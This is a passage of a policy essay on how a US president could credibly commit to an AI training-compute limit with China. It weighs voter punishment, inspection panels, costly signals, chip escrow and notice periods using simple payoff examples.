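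If the president is a Republican, the Democrats' endorsement of a limit may be less informative than Schultz's model implies. Most Democratic voters already think AI is developing too quickly, so their party would risk little by supporting one. An endorsement from Republicans who usually want to outpace China would be more informative, and it would leave the president with fewer allies ready to defend a breach. In survey experiments, Trager and Vavreck found that presidents often gain by acting against their party's image, which suggests that a Republican president might benefit from showing restraint and a Democratic one might benefit from breaking a limit.

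Party loyalty may also protect a president less than Bonilla's experiments on domestic promises imply. *Is There a Trump Effect* reports an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition in which Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Trump for empty threats. At that point, however, Republicans had not yet spent years defending his decisions in office.

Shea, Teo and Levy (2014), in *Opposition Politics and International Crises*, assume that an opposition controls some political resources and can restrict what the government does, and illustrate this with the undeclared naval war between the United States and France in 1798. The Democrats who won Congress in November could similarly refuse to fund a government training run above the limit, whatever voters thought of it. They would have less influence over a run that a company paid for itself.

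### Who decides that somebody has cheated?

Voters have to learn of a breach before they can punish it. Schultz summarises an argument by Eric Siegel that a free press, and laws that take information out of the government's control, make it harder for a democracy to deceive other countries. A law protecting laboratory employees who report an illegal training run would be one example. American voters and Chinese officials would learn of the breach at the same time.

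The government could still hide a training run behind military secrecy. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a related promise by the United States not to use overwhelming AI power to threaten another country's survival. They describe the Pentagon's special access programmes, which protect its most sensitive projects. The defence secretary can restrict some reports on these programmes to the leading members and certain staff of a few congressional committees. Patell and Guest suggest ending that practice for programmes derived from AI. If Congress did the same for large training runs, more members of the opposing party would know about them, but secrecy rules would still stop those members from telling reporters.

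Inspectors would have to find out what the data centres on the official list were doing and establish that no large one was missing from it. Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country, which companies and the armed forces would resist.

The same inspectors could also take away the president's best excuse, that China exceeded the limit first. If he decides for himself whether China has done so, he can release himself from the promise whenever he likes. The agreement could instead let him exceed the limit only after an inspection panel he doesn't control finds that China has. He could still ignore the panel, but his opponents could then point out that it disagreed with him and that both governments had chosen it to settle the question.

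If the panel's rules let China veto a finding, an honest president would be stuck with a limit that China had broken, and voters would probably forgive him for ignoring the process. One solution is to treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach. But then an American government looking for a way out could demand access to a site it knew China would never open.

### Penalties that do not depend on voters

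A president might also make a promise believable by giving up or risking something other than his approval. *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI: Fearon's tying hands and sinking costs, and the instalment costs and reducible costs that Quek (2020) added in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

| Signal | When the cost falls | CSET's examples for AI | Does it need voters to punish anyone? |
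|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if the leader breaks his word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models | Yes, unless foreign governments impose the penalty |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever he does later | Licensing and registration rules, large testing facilities | No |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever he does | Continuing verification, tools that account for AI chips in data centres | No |
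| Reducible costs | At once, but his later actions can recover some of it | Models that are easier to interpret, work on AI investment standards, alternative designs | No |

Only the first and last of these change what a leader gains by breaking his promise. In the running example, the president gets 10 if both countries keep the limit and 14 if he alone breaks it. Suppose punishment by voters would take away only 2. Breaking the limit would still be worth 12, so he would break it. Spending 3 on testing facilities would not stop him, because the money is gone either way. If he instead deposits something worth 3 that he loses if he breaks the limit, breaking the limit is worth 9 and keeping it is worth 10, so he keeps the limit.

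Sunk and instalment costs could still help if insincere leaders were unwilling to bear them. Patell and Guest argue that this fails when overwhelming power is at stake, because a government that plans to cheat will bear them too. It also wants to reassure its rival until it is ready, and it has even more to gain from doing so. Among CSET's examples of instalment costs, verification is an exception because the inspectors' findings are useful even if inspection places little burden on the government.

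A laboratory can recover its investment in interpretable models whether or not it respects a training limit, so CSET's examples of reducible costs are only loosely tied to such a limit. Quek's example, building bomb shelters for civilians, is easier to follow. The shelters cost money immediately but reduce losses in a war, so a country that does fight recovers part of what it spent. In his experiments, all four signals could make a commitment more believable when costs were high, but only reducible costs could do so when costs were low, which is encouraging for a president whose voters would not punish him much.

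Patell and Guest propose enforcing restraint through escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise. They suggest that the United States keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over, use them remotely, and accept that the host would seize or destroy them if it broke its word. Unlike a cash deposit, the chips would never have to be returned, so there would be no date after which the United States could cheat without risking them.

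The difficulty is the size of the deposit. If breaking the limit were worth 100 instead of 14, the deposit would have to be worth 88 for the president to gain nothing by breaking it, even after subtracting 2 for punishment by voters. A deposit that looked enormous when he made it might also seem trivial once powerful AI had made the country much richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows. They also admit that a dominant United States might take the chips back by force, unless the host destroyed them first. Such schemes, they acknowledge, are far outside normal national security policy.

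### The case for leaving some room

Each of these measures would make it harder for a president to break his promise for a bad reason, but could also delay him when he had a good one. If China secretly exceeded the limit and the panel took a year to say so, American laboratories might lose a lead they could not regain. Leaders in past crises preferred loopholes partly because they didn't know what their opponents would do next, and a president facing a fast-moving technology would have at least as much reason to want them.

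A notice period is a possible compromise. When Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear tests, he promised to announce any resumption in advance. An AI agreement could require 30 days' public notice before anyone exceeded the limit. Laboratories could prepare a training run during that time but not start it. Voters would then learn of an open defection before it produced any advantage, when it would hurt the president most. China would learn of it at the same time and could use the month to prepare its own run.

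Public commitments can also prevent an agreement. Levenotoğlu and Tarar (2005), in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, model two negotiators who can tell their own publics what they will insist on. A negotiator who does this gets a better deal if backing down would hurt them politically at home. But when backing down would hurt both about equally, each has a reason to make a high demand, and both end up worse off than if neither had said anything.

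Suppose the two governments are dividing the right to run 100 large clusters of AI chips, and each would accept 40 to avoid a race. If only the American president publicly vows to get at least 60, China accepts 40. If Xi makes the same vow, the demands add up to 120, and either one leader backs down or the talks fail. Yet a leader who stayed silent while the other vowed would regret it. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* extends the argument to military crises and finds that war can result when both sides seek leverage this way, even if neither is uncertain about the other. The model also gives a reason to negotiate in secret.

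This is an objection to making commitments too early. The two governments could agree on a text in private and only then stake their reputations on it. But they would probably have to revise the limit as technology changed, and leaders who had told voters that the original number was essential to safety would find it hard to accept a new one.

A strict promise could also alarm the country it was meant to reassure. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI weapons might suggest that the United States knew such weapons were close, and Chinese officials could read an elaborate training limit the same way. CSET adds that transparency can conflict with security, and that a government's signal is more credible when companies send a compatible one. Beijing would have good reason to doubt a president who announced a limit while AI lab executives promised investors much larger models.

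### A weak promise and a strong one

The president in the running example could make his promise in either of these forms, both invented. The weak version is one sentence:

> The United States will not race ahead with dangerous AI as long as China shows the same responsibility.

The strong version has the signatures of both parties' leaders in Congress:

> Until the end of 2030, nobody in the United States will train an AI model with more than 10²⁸ operations, counting any further training of an existing model. We will exceed this limit only if the inspection panel finds that China has exceeded it, or if China keeps inspectors out of a data centre for 30 days. We will give 30 days' public notice first.

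The formula from the previous section gives a rough comparison, using guesses for all the figures. It assumes that breaking either promise without an excuse carries a 12-point penalty, so that precise wording adds nothing by itself. For the weak version, voters are assumed to have a 50 percent chance of learning of a breach, and the president's excuse removes 80 percent of the penalty. For the strong version, they have a 90 percent chance, and his excuse removes only 25 percent.

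| How voters feel about the larger model | Expected change in approval, weak promise | Expected change in approval, strong promise |
|---|---|---|
| They like it (+10) | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| They are indifferent (0) | −1.2 | −8.1 |
| They dislike it (−10) | −6.2 | −17.1 |

A president who would give up 15 points for a decisive advantage breaks the weak promise in every row. He keeps the strong promise only if voters dislike the larger model, and that dislike accounts for 9 of the 17.1 points he would lose by breaking it. If voters don't mind inconsistency at all, as the failed replication of Levy and colleagues' experiment suggests, the strong promise helps only by making a breach easier to discover. He would then lose 9 points in the bottom row, which is too few to stop him.

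The signatures might matter most after the president leaves office. A new president could disown his predecessor's speech, but a senator who signed the limit in 2027 and won the presidency in 2028 would be breaking his own promise if he abandoned the limit.
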